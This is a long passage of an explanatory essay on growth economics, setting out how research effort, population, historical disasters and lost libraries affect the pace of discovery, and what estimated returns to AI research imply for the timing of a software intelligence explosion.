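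Ten societies is still a small sample, and a large island might have more tools because it has more kinds of coast to fish. Maxime Derex and colleagues avoided this problem in *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013). They showed 366 participants how to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game, and put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Members then chose what to make in each round and could learn from one another's designs. In larger groups, designs deteriorated less and improved more often, and the group was more likely to keep both skills. Because the researchers assigned the group sizes, group size must have caused the difference. But the game lasted only a few rounds, and its largest group was smaller than most hunting bands.

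Krist Vaesen and three colleagues challenged the use of such results to explain prehistory in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). Their main objection is that Henrich's learners can all copy the best person in the population, while hunter-gatherers learn many of their skills from parents and close relatives. A child who copies only her mother gains nothing from living among 5,000 people instead of 500. They also argued that the studies that find an effect of population mostly concern farmers, including those of Oceania, while studies of hunter-gatherers tend to find that climate and the risk of going hungry explain tool kits better. People may also give up a tool because they no longer need it.

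Henrich and others replied that the theory should be tested against the number of people who exchange ideas rather than the size of a named tribe, since a small band with many neighbours may belong to a large network. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody knows how many people exchanged ideas in the Stone Age. It also implies that the population figures behind the long-run curves may measure the wrong thing. For example, the world total before 1500 includes the people of the Americas, who couldn't contribute to inventions in Europe or Asia.

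### Counting what researchers produce

Modern research offers better data, since governments and firms record what they spend on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so a laboratory's equipment counts as the number of such workers the same money could have hired. If every researcher always added the same percentage to technology, as in Kremer's simplest model, technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers would stay constant.

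The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law for computer chips. Keeping it going in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity halved about once a decade. For the whole American economy, the paper uses the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41. According to the blog Nintil, a later study applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

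These results are strong evidence against a φ of 1, but the estimates of how far below 1 it lies vary widely. If λ is 1, so that researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the chip figures imply a φ of about 0.8. The eighteen-fold increase in researchers is small compared with the roughly million-fold increase in transistors per chip over the same four decades. For the economy as a whole, φ is about −2.1. Each gain in productivity seems to make the next one much harder, so even the absolute amount that a researcher adds each year shrinks quickly.

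### Harder to find, or harder to use?

The method assumes that a given increase in ideas always produces the same increase in output. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched American patents to census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They tested separately whether research still produced as many patents and whether patents still produced as much growth.

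Fort and colleagues find that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Earlier studies found a decline partly because they looked at firms listed on the stock market. Fort and colleagues also find a decline among those firms, but inventors increasingly worked elsewhere. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, those unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, fell from 73% to 12%. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar also rose, which makes it harder to attribute the result to trivial patents.

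Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s about 39% more. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that firms achieved for other reasons declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may have begun to benefit less from one another's ideas, though their data don't settle this.

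The disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. If every patent adds the same absolute amount to knowledge, a steady number of patents per researcher means that φ is 0, and a rising number means that it is above 0. Either result contradicts an estimate of −2.1, but φ could still be below 1, in which case a fixed number of researchers would produce a falling percentage growth rate. Patents also cover only some ideas. If unpatented ideas matter more for growth and have become harder to find, both studies could be right about what they measured.

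*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five ways of measuring research productivity and finds that they don't move together. It cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who describe a "production-progress gap" in which the number of publications grew by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of disruptive or breakthrough work levelled off. More scientists write more papers, but whether they also make more breakthroughs depends heavily on how breakthroughs are counted.

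### What the trends say about λ and φ

Even with perfect measures, a steady trend reveals only r, which equals λ/(1 − φ), and not λ and φ separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates r by dividing the growth rate of knowledge by that of research effort. For the American economy, the figures of Bloom and colleagues give an r of about 0.32, so a 10% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 3%. If λ is 1, φ must be about −2.1. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, the same record gives a φ of about −0.55. Duplicated work could therefore account for much of what looks like a shortage of good ideas.

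*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, which it describes as conservative, and cites evidence that λ is above 0.5. With a λ of 0.75, 100 times the research effort makes discovery only about 30 times as fast. The paper calculates that to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start to speed up progress tenfold, then grow by 40% a year as ideas became harder to find. By the end, it would be about 620 times the original level. This calculation treats research as pure thought, although experiments also take time and equipment.

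The figures from Fort and colleagues imply an elasticity of 0.26 rising to 0.48, but this isn't quite λ because it describes one firm spending more while its rivals carry on as before. If every firm spent more, the total might rise by less because some would race for the same patents, or it could rise by more if they learned from one another. Fort and colleagues also don't claim that the relation is causal, since a firm with a promising idea may raise its spending because of the idea.

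A sudden change in the number of researchers could distinguish the effects of the two parameters better than a gradual trend can. If a war or an expulsion removed half the scientists in a field, the stock of knowledge would hardly change at first, so the immediate fall in discoveries would mostly reflect λ.

### Why falling returns may not prevent a blow-up

The condition for a runaway loop is easier to meet when an economy also reinvests its output in machines, people and research. The value of r then only has to exceed the share of output that goes to inputs that don't grow with the economy, such as land. A runaway loop may therefore be possible even if 10% more research eventually raises productivity by only 3%.

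In Kremer's Malthusian world, land is the only such input. At his generous estimate of land's share, one third, an r of 0.32 just fails the test, and population would grow at a nearly constant rate instead of accelerating. If land's share is one tenth, the same r passes easily. The ancient acceleration could therefore have happened even if returns to research had been as low as they appear today. Nobody knows whether they were that low, and ideas may have been much easier to find when most inventions were simple.

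Roodman makes this argument with a fuller model, in which capital, population and skills each account for 30% of output and natural resources for the remaining 10%. His model measures research input in money rather than people, so he recalculated the American figures of Bloom and colleagues to match. Dividing research spending by consumer prices instead of wages makes the input grow faster, which lowers φ from −2.1 to −3. His model still has no stable resting point, because that would require a φ below −9.

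If φ is −3, r is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Doubling research eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.25, and doubling capital, population and skills multiplies output by 2^0.9. Together they multiply output by 2^1.15, or about 2.2. Because output more than doubles, the economy can then more than double every input again, and growth accelerates. If φ is −9, r is 0.1, so output exactly doubles and growth no longer accelerates.

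Lower returns delay the date considerably. On the explosive path of Roodman's model, an economy growing at 3% a year is about 90 years from the explosion if φ is −0.5, the value in his example, and about 260 years from it if φ is −3.

The argument also depends on population growing when output does, which it no longer does after the demographic transition. Population's 30% share is then added to the 10% for natural resources, so r would have to be above 0.4. Both 0.25 and 0.32 fall well short. For a φ of −3, diminishing returns therefore rule out a blow-up in Roodman's model only in combination with small families. This combination matches what happened after 1960 better than either explanation does alone. It also means that AI could restore the loop, as Alexander suggests, without ideas becoming any easier to find.

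### Which people count

Kremer reconciled ancient and modern growth with a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2, which gives an r of 2, about six times the American figure. Much of the gap arises because Kremer counted everyone alive, while Bloom and colleagues counted researchers. The number of researchers grew much faster than the population in the twentieth century, so the same growth in technology gives a lower r when measured against researchers than against population.

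The distinction between population and the number of researchers matters less for the distant past. If about the same small share of people invented things in every century, doubling the population doubled the number of inventors. In modern times that share has changed greatly. Charles Jones argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years because education improved, talented people faced fewer barriers and a rising share of the world's workers did research. Once these gains run out, growth could slow a lot even if the population stays the same.

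Raising the share of people who do research probably also does less for discovery than raising the population by the same factor. Doubling a country's population gives it about twice as many exceptional scientists, but doubling its research staff from the same population means recruiting people who were less suited to the work or less interested in it. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu in which such recruitment lowers average research productivity for a time, even though ideas are no harder to find. Modern figures may therefore understate what a larger population would contribute.

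Training also takes up a growing share of each career. According to earlier work by a different economist, Benjamin Jones, as a field accumulates knowledge, inventors make their first invention at an older age and work in larger teams. Newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier, and each can master less of it alone. So two research populations of the same size can differ greatly in what they discover, depending on their schools, instruments and colleagues.

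The world still has a large reserve of people who could do research. Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. He calls this the prospect of "finding new Einsteins". On this view, a world with a steady population could speed up discovery for decades by educating people already alive.

Groups can innovate more when their members are only partly connected. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd had groups of six develop solutions in a computer game. Groups whose members could all see one another's work did worse than groups split into smaller parts that exchanged ideas only occasionally. Members of the fully connected groups all copied the best early solution, while the separate parts tried different approaches and could later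 combine them. A research community that doubles in size but works on the same few ideas may therefore make much less than twice as many discoveries.

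## What plagues and lost libraries did to the growth of knowledge

A plague kills people but leaves most of their ideas intact, while a library fire can destroy ideas that existed nowhere else, even if no one dies. A society that loses knowledge, as the islanders did when they forgot how to fish, may not recover until someone rediscovers it. The two disasters can therefore delay the blow-up date by very different amounts.

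### A temporary loss and a lasting one

Suppose a plague kills a fifth of the world's researchers, and the gap then closes evenly over 150 years. Discovery slows to 80% of its normal pace and climbs back to 100%, so it averages 90% over the whole period. The missing 10% equals 15 years of discovery at the normal pace. From then on, knowledge follows its old growth curve 15 years late. The delay is the same whether the intelligence explosion is 700 or 7,000 years away, provided there is time to recover.

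Now suppose that nobody dies in the disaster itself, but the world loses knowledge that it needs to feed a fifth of its people. The population shrinks to the new Malthusian limit and stays there until new discoveries raise it. Since the remaining time is proportional to y^(−B), a fall in the limit by a fraction f gives

delay = remaining time × [(1 − f)^(−B) − 1].

With 700 years remaining, f of 0.2 and B of 1, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25, and the delay is 175 years. The world returns to the size it had 175 years earlier and has to repeat those years of growth.

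| Loss | Delay if 700 years remain | Delay if 100 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of researchers, regained over 150 years | 15 years | 14 years |
| A fifth of the sustainable population, B = 1 | 175 years | 25 years |
| A fifth of the sustainable population, B = 0.55 | 91 years | 13 years |

The lasting loss causes a shorter delay when the date is near because growth is faster by then. The delay from the plague falls slightly, to 14 years, because the blow-up arrives before the population has finished recovering.

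These figures are based on the assumptions that discovery is proportional to the number of researchers and that the survivors keep every skill. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, the plague delays the growth of knowledge by about 8 years instead of 15, because many of the dead were working on the same problems as the living. A very small population may also lose skills, as seems to have happened in Tasmania.

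The library case assumes that people rediscover the lost knowledge no faster than they found it the first time. Copies in another city would shorten the delay, and so might a surviving reference to the lost idea, because people would know what to look for. But the loss need not be large to do this much damage. If population is proportional to the cube of technology, losing about 7% of technology lowers the limit by a fifth.

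### How many people the Black Death killed

The Black Death is the standard example of a temporary loss. The plague reached Sicily from the Crimea in October 1347 and crossed Europe and the Middle East within five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a review of the evidence, gives a population-weighted average death rate of 40% across 274 places. Some historians put the toll as high as 60%.

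Jedwab and colleagues call the plague a comparatively pure population shock because it left buildings, tools, livestock and fields untouched. It killed about 80% of the people in Trento but only 45% in nearby Verona, and Milan escaped fairly lightly. A city's size, density and trade links did little to predict its death rate, so later differences between cities are more likely to come from the deaths than from how rich the cities already were.

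The 40% figure comes mostly from places that kept records. Adam Izdebski and colleagues (2022) instead looked for evidence of the plague in ancient pollen, since weeds and trees should have replaced grain where many farmers died. They found this change in Scandinavia, France and central Italy, among other regions, but found that farming continued in much of central and eastern Europe, in Ireland and in parts of Spain. The death toll across Europe may therefore have been lower than the written records suggest.

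Recovery took longer than the 150 years assumed in the illustration. England had around 5 million people in 1300 and about 3 million in 1500. One reason, noted on Slate Star Codex, is that plague returned to England in 1361, 1369 and 1375, and continued to recur for three centuries. Cities, by contrast, had on average regained their old size by 1500, but mainly because people moved in from the countryside, where more than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500.

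Suppose Europe's population stayed 40% below its old level for a century and then recovered steadily over another 150 years. Europe would have lost 40 years of discovery in the first period and 30 in the second. If Europeans were about a fifth of humanity, and everyone had the same chance of inventing something, the world would have lost about 14 years, so even the worst epidemic in European history would have moved the date by much less than a century.

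The number of scholars also recovered sooner than the population. Oxford had about 1,190 students before the plague and 1,090 around the time it struck, but nearly 1,550 by the end of the century, when England's population was still far below its old level. Europeans also produced more books per person after the plague, even before printing. Medieval universities mainly trained clergy and lawyers, so these figures are little help in judging who improved ploughs or mills. But they do suggest that a society can protect learning by moving a larger share of the survivors into it.

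### Did the plague speed Europe up?

Some economists go further and argue that the plague hastened European growth. The first step of their argument is easy to accept, which is that survivors had more land each and employers had to compete for workers. English wages fell by about 20% in the first two years, while crops rotted and prices soared, but then roughly doubled.

In the standard Malthusian model, that gain lasts only until the population recovers. To explain why incomes stayed up, Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, change one part of the model by letting death rates rise with income over a certain range.

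The reason is that people and rulers spent the money in ways that raised the death rate. Once people have enough to eat, they spend a larger share of any extra income on cloth, tools and other manufactured goods. Craftsmen made most of these in cities, so cities grew. European cities were filthy and crowded, and more people died in them than were born there. Richer subjects also paid more tax, which kings spent on wars, and marching armies spread disease. From 1500 to 1800, Europe's great powers were at war with one another in about nine years out of ten. Growing trade also carried infections further.

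Higher income therefore helped to hold the population down, and the smaller population kept income high. The model has two stable states, one poor with low death rates and one richer with high death rates. After a small epidemic, the economy returns to the poor state, but the Black Death was large enough to push it past the threshold between the two. When Voigtländer and Voth put historical values into the model, it accounted for Europe's higher incomes and larger cities in 1700 without assuming any technological change. They think China stayed in the poor state because its cities were healthier and it was usually united, so higher incomes did not lead to deadlier towns or constant war.

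This explains how Europe became richer, but not how it came to discover things faster. If inventions depend only on the number of people, the three horsemen delayed discovery by keeping the population down. The plague could have brought the date forward only if each survivor became much more inventive. If 40% of people died, each survivor would have had to invent 67% more just to keep the total the same. With land's share of output at one third, the same loss would have raised income per person by only about 19%.

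Larger cities could have made up some of the difference, since craftsmen who live near one another can share knowledge and specialise more. Across 15 countries, Jedwab and colleagues find that places with more plague deaths later became more urban. By that relationship, a 40% death rate went with an urban share 6 to 10 percentage points higher by 1750. However, this is only a correlation, and Europe's overall urban share rose by just 5 percentage points over the same period.

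### The same plague with opposite results

The main objection to the optimistic story is that it holds only in some places. In southern Europe, incomes eventually fell back as the population recovered. In Spain, income per person fell after the plague, probably because the country already had plenty of land and too few workers. Fewer people also meant fewer customers, which made specialisation and long-distance trade less profitable. An economy could lose more from this than it gained from extra land.

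English wage records may also overstate how much incomes rose. They come mostly from labourers on large farms and building sites, who could not count on work all year. By the mid-fifteenth century, the English also had about twice as many weekday holidays as before 1348. For people who worked fewer days, yearly income rose less than daily wages.

Egypt contrasts sharply with western Europe. Rain watered most of western Europe's fields, so farmers could abandon the worst land and live better on the rest. Egyptian farmers depended on canals and dykes that needed the same upkeep however few people were left to do it. Jedwab and colleagues, citing the historian Stuart Borsch, report that the irrigation system fell into disrepair, floods damaged the land, and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs harder. Real wages in Cairo also fell.

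In terms of the earlier calculation, a temporary loss had become a lasting one. The Egyptians still knew how to irrigate, but with the canals in ruins the land could no longer feed as many people. An epidemic doesn't directly destroy knowledge or equipment, but it may leave too few people to maintain them.

Politics also shaped the outcome. Landlords everywhere had a reason to tie scarce workers to their estates. In England they failed because individual landlords broke with the others and paid the going wage. The number of serfs there fell from about 2 million before the plague to a few thousand by 1500. In eastern Europe, where workers had fewer towns to run away to, lords imposed serfdom or tightened it after 1500.

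The claim that the plague made north-western Europe rich therefore depends on much more than the plague, including rain-fed farms, weak landlords and deadly towns. The claim may still be right, but even a forecaster in 1350 who knew exactly how many people had died couldn't have worked out whether the survivors would end up richer or poorer.

### What the library of Alexandria held

The library of Alexandria is the usual example of lost knowledge, as the Black Death is of lost population. The Ptolemies, the Greek kings who ruled Egypt after Alexander the Great, founded it in the early third century BC. Ancient writers' estimates of its collection range from 200,000 to 700,000 papyrus rolls.

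The historian Roger Bagnall's *Alexandria: Library of Dreams* (2002) showed that those numbers are implausible. At least a few words survive from about 625 Greek authors born before the end of the third century BC. If each had filled 50 rolls, which is generous, their complete works would have come to 31,250 rolls. The library surely also owned duplicates and books by authors now unknown, but to reach half a million rolls, it would have needed about 15 of these for every roll in that total.

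Nobody knows when the Library of Alexandria ended, and it may not have been destroyed in a single disaster. Julius Caesar started a fire in the harbour in 48 BC that burned some books, perhaps in warehouses by the docks. Fighting wrecked the palace quarter in the 270s. In about 391 a Christian crowd destroyed the temple of Serapis, which had once housed a smaller collection but may have held no books by then. The story that an Arab conqueror used the books to heat the city's baths first appears more than five centuries after the conquest.

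Bagnall thinks the Library of Alexandria was lost mainly because its rolls decayed and weren't replaced, rather than because any one culprit destroyed it. Papyrus rolls wear out with use and rot in damp air, and Alexandria is on the coast. Any roll from the time of the first Ptolemies would have needed replacing long before late antiquity, so the library could last only while somebody kept paying for new copies. He takes rulers' loss of interest in maintaining a great library as a sign that a dark age had begun, and doesn't think the library's loss caused it.

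A ruler could also drive out a city's scholars while its books stayed. Around 145 BC, Ptolemy VIII expelled many of Alexandria's intellectuals, who had backed his rival. An ancient historian wrote that the exiles had to teach for a living and so spread education through other Greek cities. Much of Alexandria's research population had moved elsewhere in the Greek world.

### How much copies elsewhere saved

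Most of the library's rolls were copies, and other cities had copies too. Athens, Pergamon and later Rome had notable libraries, and many scholars owned books. Euclid's geometry, Ptolemy's astronomy and much of Galen's medicine reached the modern world because people kept copying them in Greek and often translated them into Arabic and Latin.

Aristarchus of Samos argued in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, but his book on the subject is lost, and the best evidence for it is a short passage in Archimedes. Archimedes' own *Method*, which found areas and volumes with reasoning that resembles calculus, was nearly lost too. It survived in one medieval copy, which a scribe scraped down and reused for a prayer book. The Danish scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg recognised the text in 1906, more than two centuries after Newton and Leibniz had developed calculus without it.

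Mathematicians might have developed calculus sooner if they had all read the *Method*. But Newton and Leibniz still developed it independently, which suggests that the idea could be discovered without the book once enough people knew the necessary algebra. Losing a book delays discovery most when nobody is close to having the same idea.

Practical skills can be lost even when no library burns. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device that divers found in a shipwreck in 1901, used dozens of bronze gears to predict eclipses and the positions of the Sun and Moon. Archaeologists know of no gearing as complicated again until the astronomical clocks of the fourteenth century. Its makers probably taught their craft to apprentices, and a written description would have been a poor substitute for that training once the workshops closed.

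Suppose the fire at Alexandria in 48 BC had lowered the population the world could feed by 1%. About 2,070 years remained until 2026, so with B of 1 the fire would have delayed the date by 21 years. Even 1% looks too high, because the knowledge that fed the ancient world was in the heads of millions of farmers, and much of the library's collection was poetry, history and commentary. The calculation could still understate the delay, since a lost work of mathematics might not have helped feed anyone at the time but mattered a great deal 1,500 years later.

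### Estimating how many books are missing

Nobody can count the books that left no trace, but there is a way to estimate their number. Mike Kestemont and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, borrowed it from ecologists, who have the same problem with animals they never see. If many species in a survey turn up only once, there are probably many more that didn't turn up at all. In the simplest version,

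missing works ≈ (works with one surviving copy)² / (2 × works with two surviving copies).

If 100 works survive in one copy and 50 in two, the formula gives a minimum estimate of 100²/(2 × 50) = 100 other works lost completely.

Kestemont and colleagues applied this approach to medieval tales of knights and heroes in six languages. They estimated that about 9% of the manuscripts survive, but about 68% of the works do. The share of works is higher because a work survives if even one copy does. If each copy independently had a 9% chance of surviving, a work with one copy would have a 91% chance of being lost, compared with 39% for a work with ten copies and less than 1% for a work with fifty.

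Survival also varied by language. Roughly four fifths of the Irish and Icelandic works survive, but only about two fifths of the English ones. This seems to be partly because some literatures were copied more evenly than others. When scribes spend most of their time on a few favourites, the other works exist in very few copies and are easily lost.

Popular stories were probably more likely to survive than science, since a treatise on conic sections had few readers and so few copies. Copies also protect a work much less if they are all in the same place. In AD 192, a fire in Rome destroyed a storehouse where the physician Galen kept many of his books. He had ordered second copies to send to his house in Campania, but some of them were still in the storehouse when it burned.

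The same distinction matters for Baghdad, which a Mongol army sacked in 1258. Later writers told of so many books thrown into the Tigris that the water ran black with ink. No reliable count exists of what the city lost, and some works must have existed only there. But Baghdad was one of many centres of learning in the Islamic world, with others in Cairo, Damascus and Spain. The astronomer Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, who was with the Mongol army, collected books for an observatory at Maragha, in what is now Iran, where work began in 1259. The historian Michal Biran has found that Baghdad's libraries were soon in use again.

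### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

Ancient disasters left too few records to separate the effect of losing people from that of losing buildings or books. Events in the twentieth century happened to separate these effects, and the data on them are much better.

In April 1933 Germany's Nazi government passed a law that forced Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars out of their university posts. About 15% of the country's physicists and nearly a fifth of its mathematicians lost their jobs. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed university buildings in some cities and spared them in others. No department lost staff or buildings because its research was already getting worse, so the two events come close to an experiment.

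*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares German university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with those that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

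The loss of leading scientists did the most damage, partly because good scientists attract others, so a department without them keeps making weaker appointments. A university is therefore quite unlike the population in the plague example, because a department can fill its empty posts within a few years and its output may still not recover.

Other countries gained much of what Germany lost, because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated, as the exiles from Alexandria had done. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in a 2014 study that patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry where émigrés from Germany had worked, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The world therefore lost less than German universities did, and could even have gained in some fields, whereas no other country gains the scientists who die in a plague.

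The death of a leading scientist can sometimes make it easier for newcomers to enter a field. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died mid-career. Their collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with them published about 8% more, and these newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become influential. A few leading figures can discourage newcomers without meaning to. This probably applies only to scattered deaths, since a plague that killed a fifth of all scientists would kill many of the newcomers too.

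### When scientists stopped reading one another

The First World War cut scientists off from one another's work, though most of them were still alive and in their posts. Before 1914, a chemist in Chicago would routinely read German journals. The war delayed foreign journals and cancelled conferences, and when it ended, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the damage using lists of the world's university scientists and the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from the home country. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers showed no such fall. A patriotic refusal to cite the enemy should have reduced those too, so most scientists probably hadn't seen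 the new research.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether this slowed discovery by comparing fields that had relied on the other side's best work with fields that had relied on their own country's. After 1914, the output of American biochemists, who had depended on research from abroad, fell by about 30% compared with that of American biologists, who had depended mostly on American research. Scientists in cut-off fields also did less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

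Other wartime disruptions to science could have caused some of this. But the results held when the economists accounted for changes over time specific to each country group and each field, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas. Scientists in the fields that had relied on foreign research also hadn't died in unusual numbers, according to about 6,500 obituaries.

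Losing access to a small part of the literature caused much of the harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign papers suffered at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost far more output than the rest. Losing access to a few hundred outstanding papers may matter more than losing a whole library of ordinary ones, so the number of rolls at Alexandria may be a poor measure of how much its loss mattered.

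Unlike lost books, the journals that went unread during the boycott still existed, so scientists could catch up after it formally ended in 1926. If the most dependent fields worked at 70% of their normal pace for 12 years, they lost less than four years of research. A permanent break would be far more serious, because each side would have to make the other's discoveries for itself. The Old World and the Americas were in roughly that situation before 1492.

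Of the three kinds of loss, losing buildings did the least harm in these studies. Departments recovered from the bombing, and losing a given percentage of scientists did four times as much harm from the start as losing the same percentage of buildings. Physicists today depend much more on expensive machines, so losing a large laboratory could do more harm now than in 1944.

People and access are harder to rank, because the studies measure them in different ways. For a single university, losing its best scientists seems worst, because that damage lasted longest. For the world as a whole, the break in scientific exchange may have done more harm than the dismissals, because dismissed scientists could continue their work in another country, while the break slowed scientists on both sides. If the scientists the Nazis dismissed had all died in 1933 instead of emigrating, the dismissals would probably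 have done more harm.

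## AI researchers and the timing of an intelligence explosion

An AI company with enough computers can add AI researchers in minutes by running more copies of a program, while a university that loses its best scientists may need decades to recover. Alexander's argument that AI would let societies turn money into researchers again depends on this difference.

Better software adds AI researchers too, because the same computers can then run more copies of the program. Those copies can look for the next improvement, so in principle this loop could produce an intelligence explosion without any new chips or people.

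### When better software pays for itself

Chan and colleagues study the case in which AI does all AI research. As in the older growth models, progress speeds up if r, the return to research effort, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Here, r is above 1 if a lasting doubling of research effort eventually more than doubles software quality, and with it the number of AI researchers.

Their worked example uses a λ of 1.40 and a φ of about −0.01, which makes r about 1.39. They start from an estimate that better software halves the computing power needed to train a given system every 4.5 months. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. On the same figures, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months.

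A λ of 1.40 is strange, though, because it implies that ten times as many researchers would make discoveries 25 times as fast. Duplicated work should keep the gain below tenfold. With a λ of 0.5, ten times as many researchers make discoveries only about 3.2 times as fast, even if nothing else is scarce. The table changes only λ, keeping r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| | λ = 1.40 | λ = 0.5 |
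|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 91% |
| Time to the blow-up | 19 months | 49 months |
| The same with ten times the AI researchers | 3 weeks | 15 months |
| The same with half the AI researchers | 50 months | 69 months |

The value of r determines whether the loop runs away, but the date also depends on λ and on how many AI researchers there are at the start. The date in the 1960 equation also depended on the size of a population, but the number of AI researchers depends on how many chips a company has and what it uses them for, so it can change much faster than a human population.

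The three-week figure suggests that the model leaves out the time needed to train new systems. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more, so by the third doubling, software in the first example is improving faster than anyone could train a new system. Ord's objection that each round of a real feedback loop takes time therefore matters early on. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a system after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

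### Estimates of the return

The values in the example are averages from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values at which the loop would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, so they left out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

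Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also conclude that feedback from AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden build on that result in a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement adds little evidence. Besiroglu also wrote a survey, *Estimating Idea Production*, with Ege Erdil and Ho. According to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the survey found that returns could be high enough for an explosion, but its evidence was imperfect and differed between kinds of software.

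All these estimates cover years when computing power grew very quickly, which is a weakness because some software improvements help much more at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains to systems trained with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains to those trained with little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software might therefore improve more slowly, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

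However, developers may have found methods that suit large systems because they were building large systems. With fewer chips, they might have looked for different improvements. The estimates of r could also be too low, since most leave out improvements made after the main training run.

### Tasks that only people can do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers what happens while people still do part of AI research. It separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power gets done on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, companies end up with a huge number of AI workers that can't do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

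The paper's formula gives a limit on what extra AI workers can achieve. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, then even unlimited computing power can multiply research effort by at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The paper sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about six times the effort of the human researchers alone. If AI can do 90% of them, it is about 370 times. The number of AI workers is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research as long as people have to do a large share of the tasks. However, AI never has to take over the last task for an explosion to happen. The human share only has to keep shrinking fast enough.

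The paper uses recent data to estimate returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. The efficiency estimate is barely above 1, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When the paper draws all the uncertain values at random, 49% of the simulations end in an explosion. The share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by about a factor of ten. The 49% also comes from a model in which computing power for experiments and training never runs short.

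A self-improvement loop could also start and then stall. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that improves only one part of the training process. Suppose two steps each use half the computing power. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for one, the whole process would be only twice as efficient, and progress would then depend on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone watching only the early months could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

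### Whether experiments run short

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and a larger workforce has to share those computers. Whitfill and Wu studied how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so they could see how the companies responded.

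The first model measures computing power directly. When salaries rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This suggests that computing power and employees can easily replace each other, so a shortage of computers need not stop a growing AI workforce.

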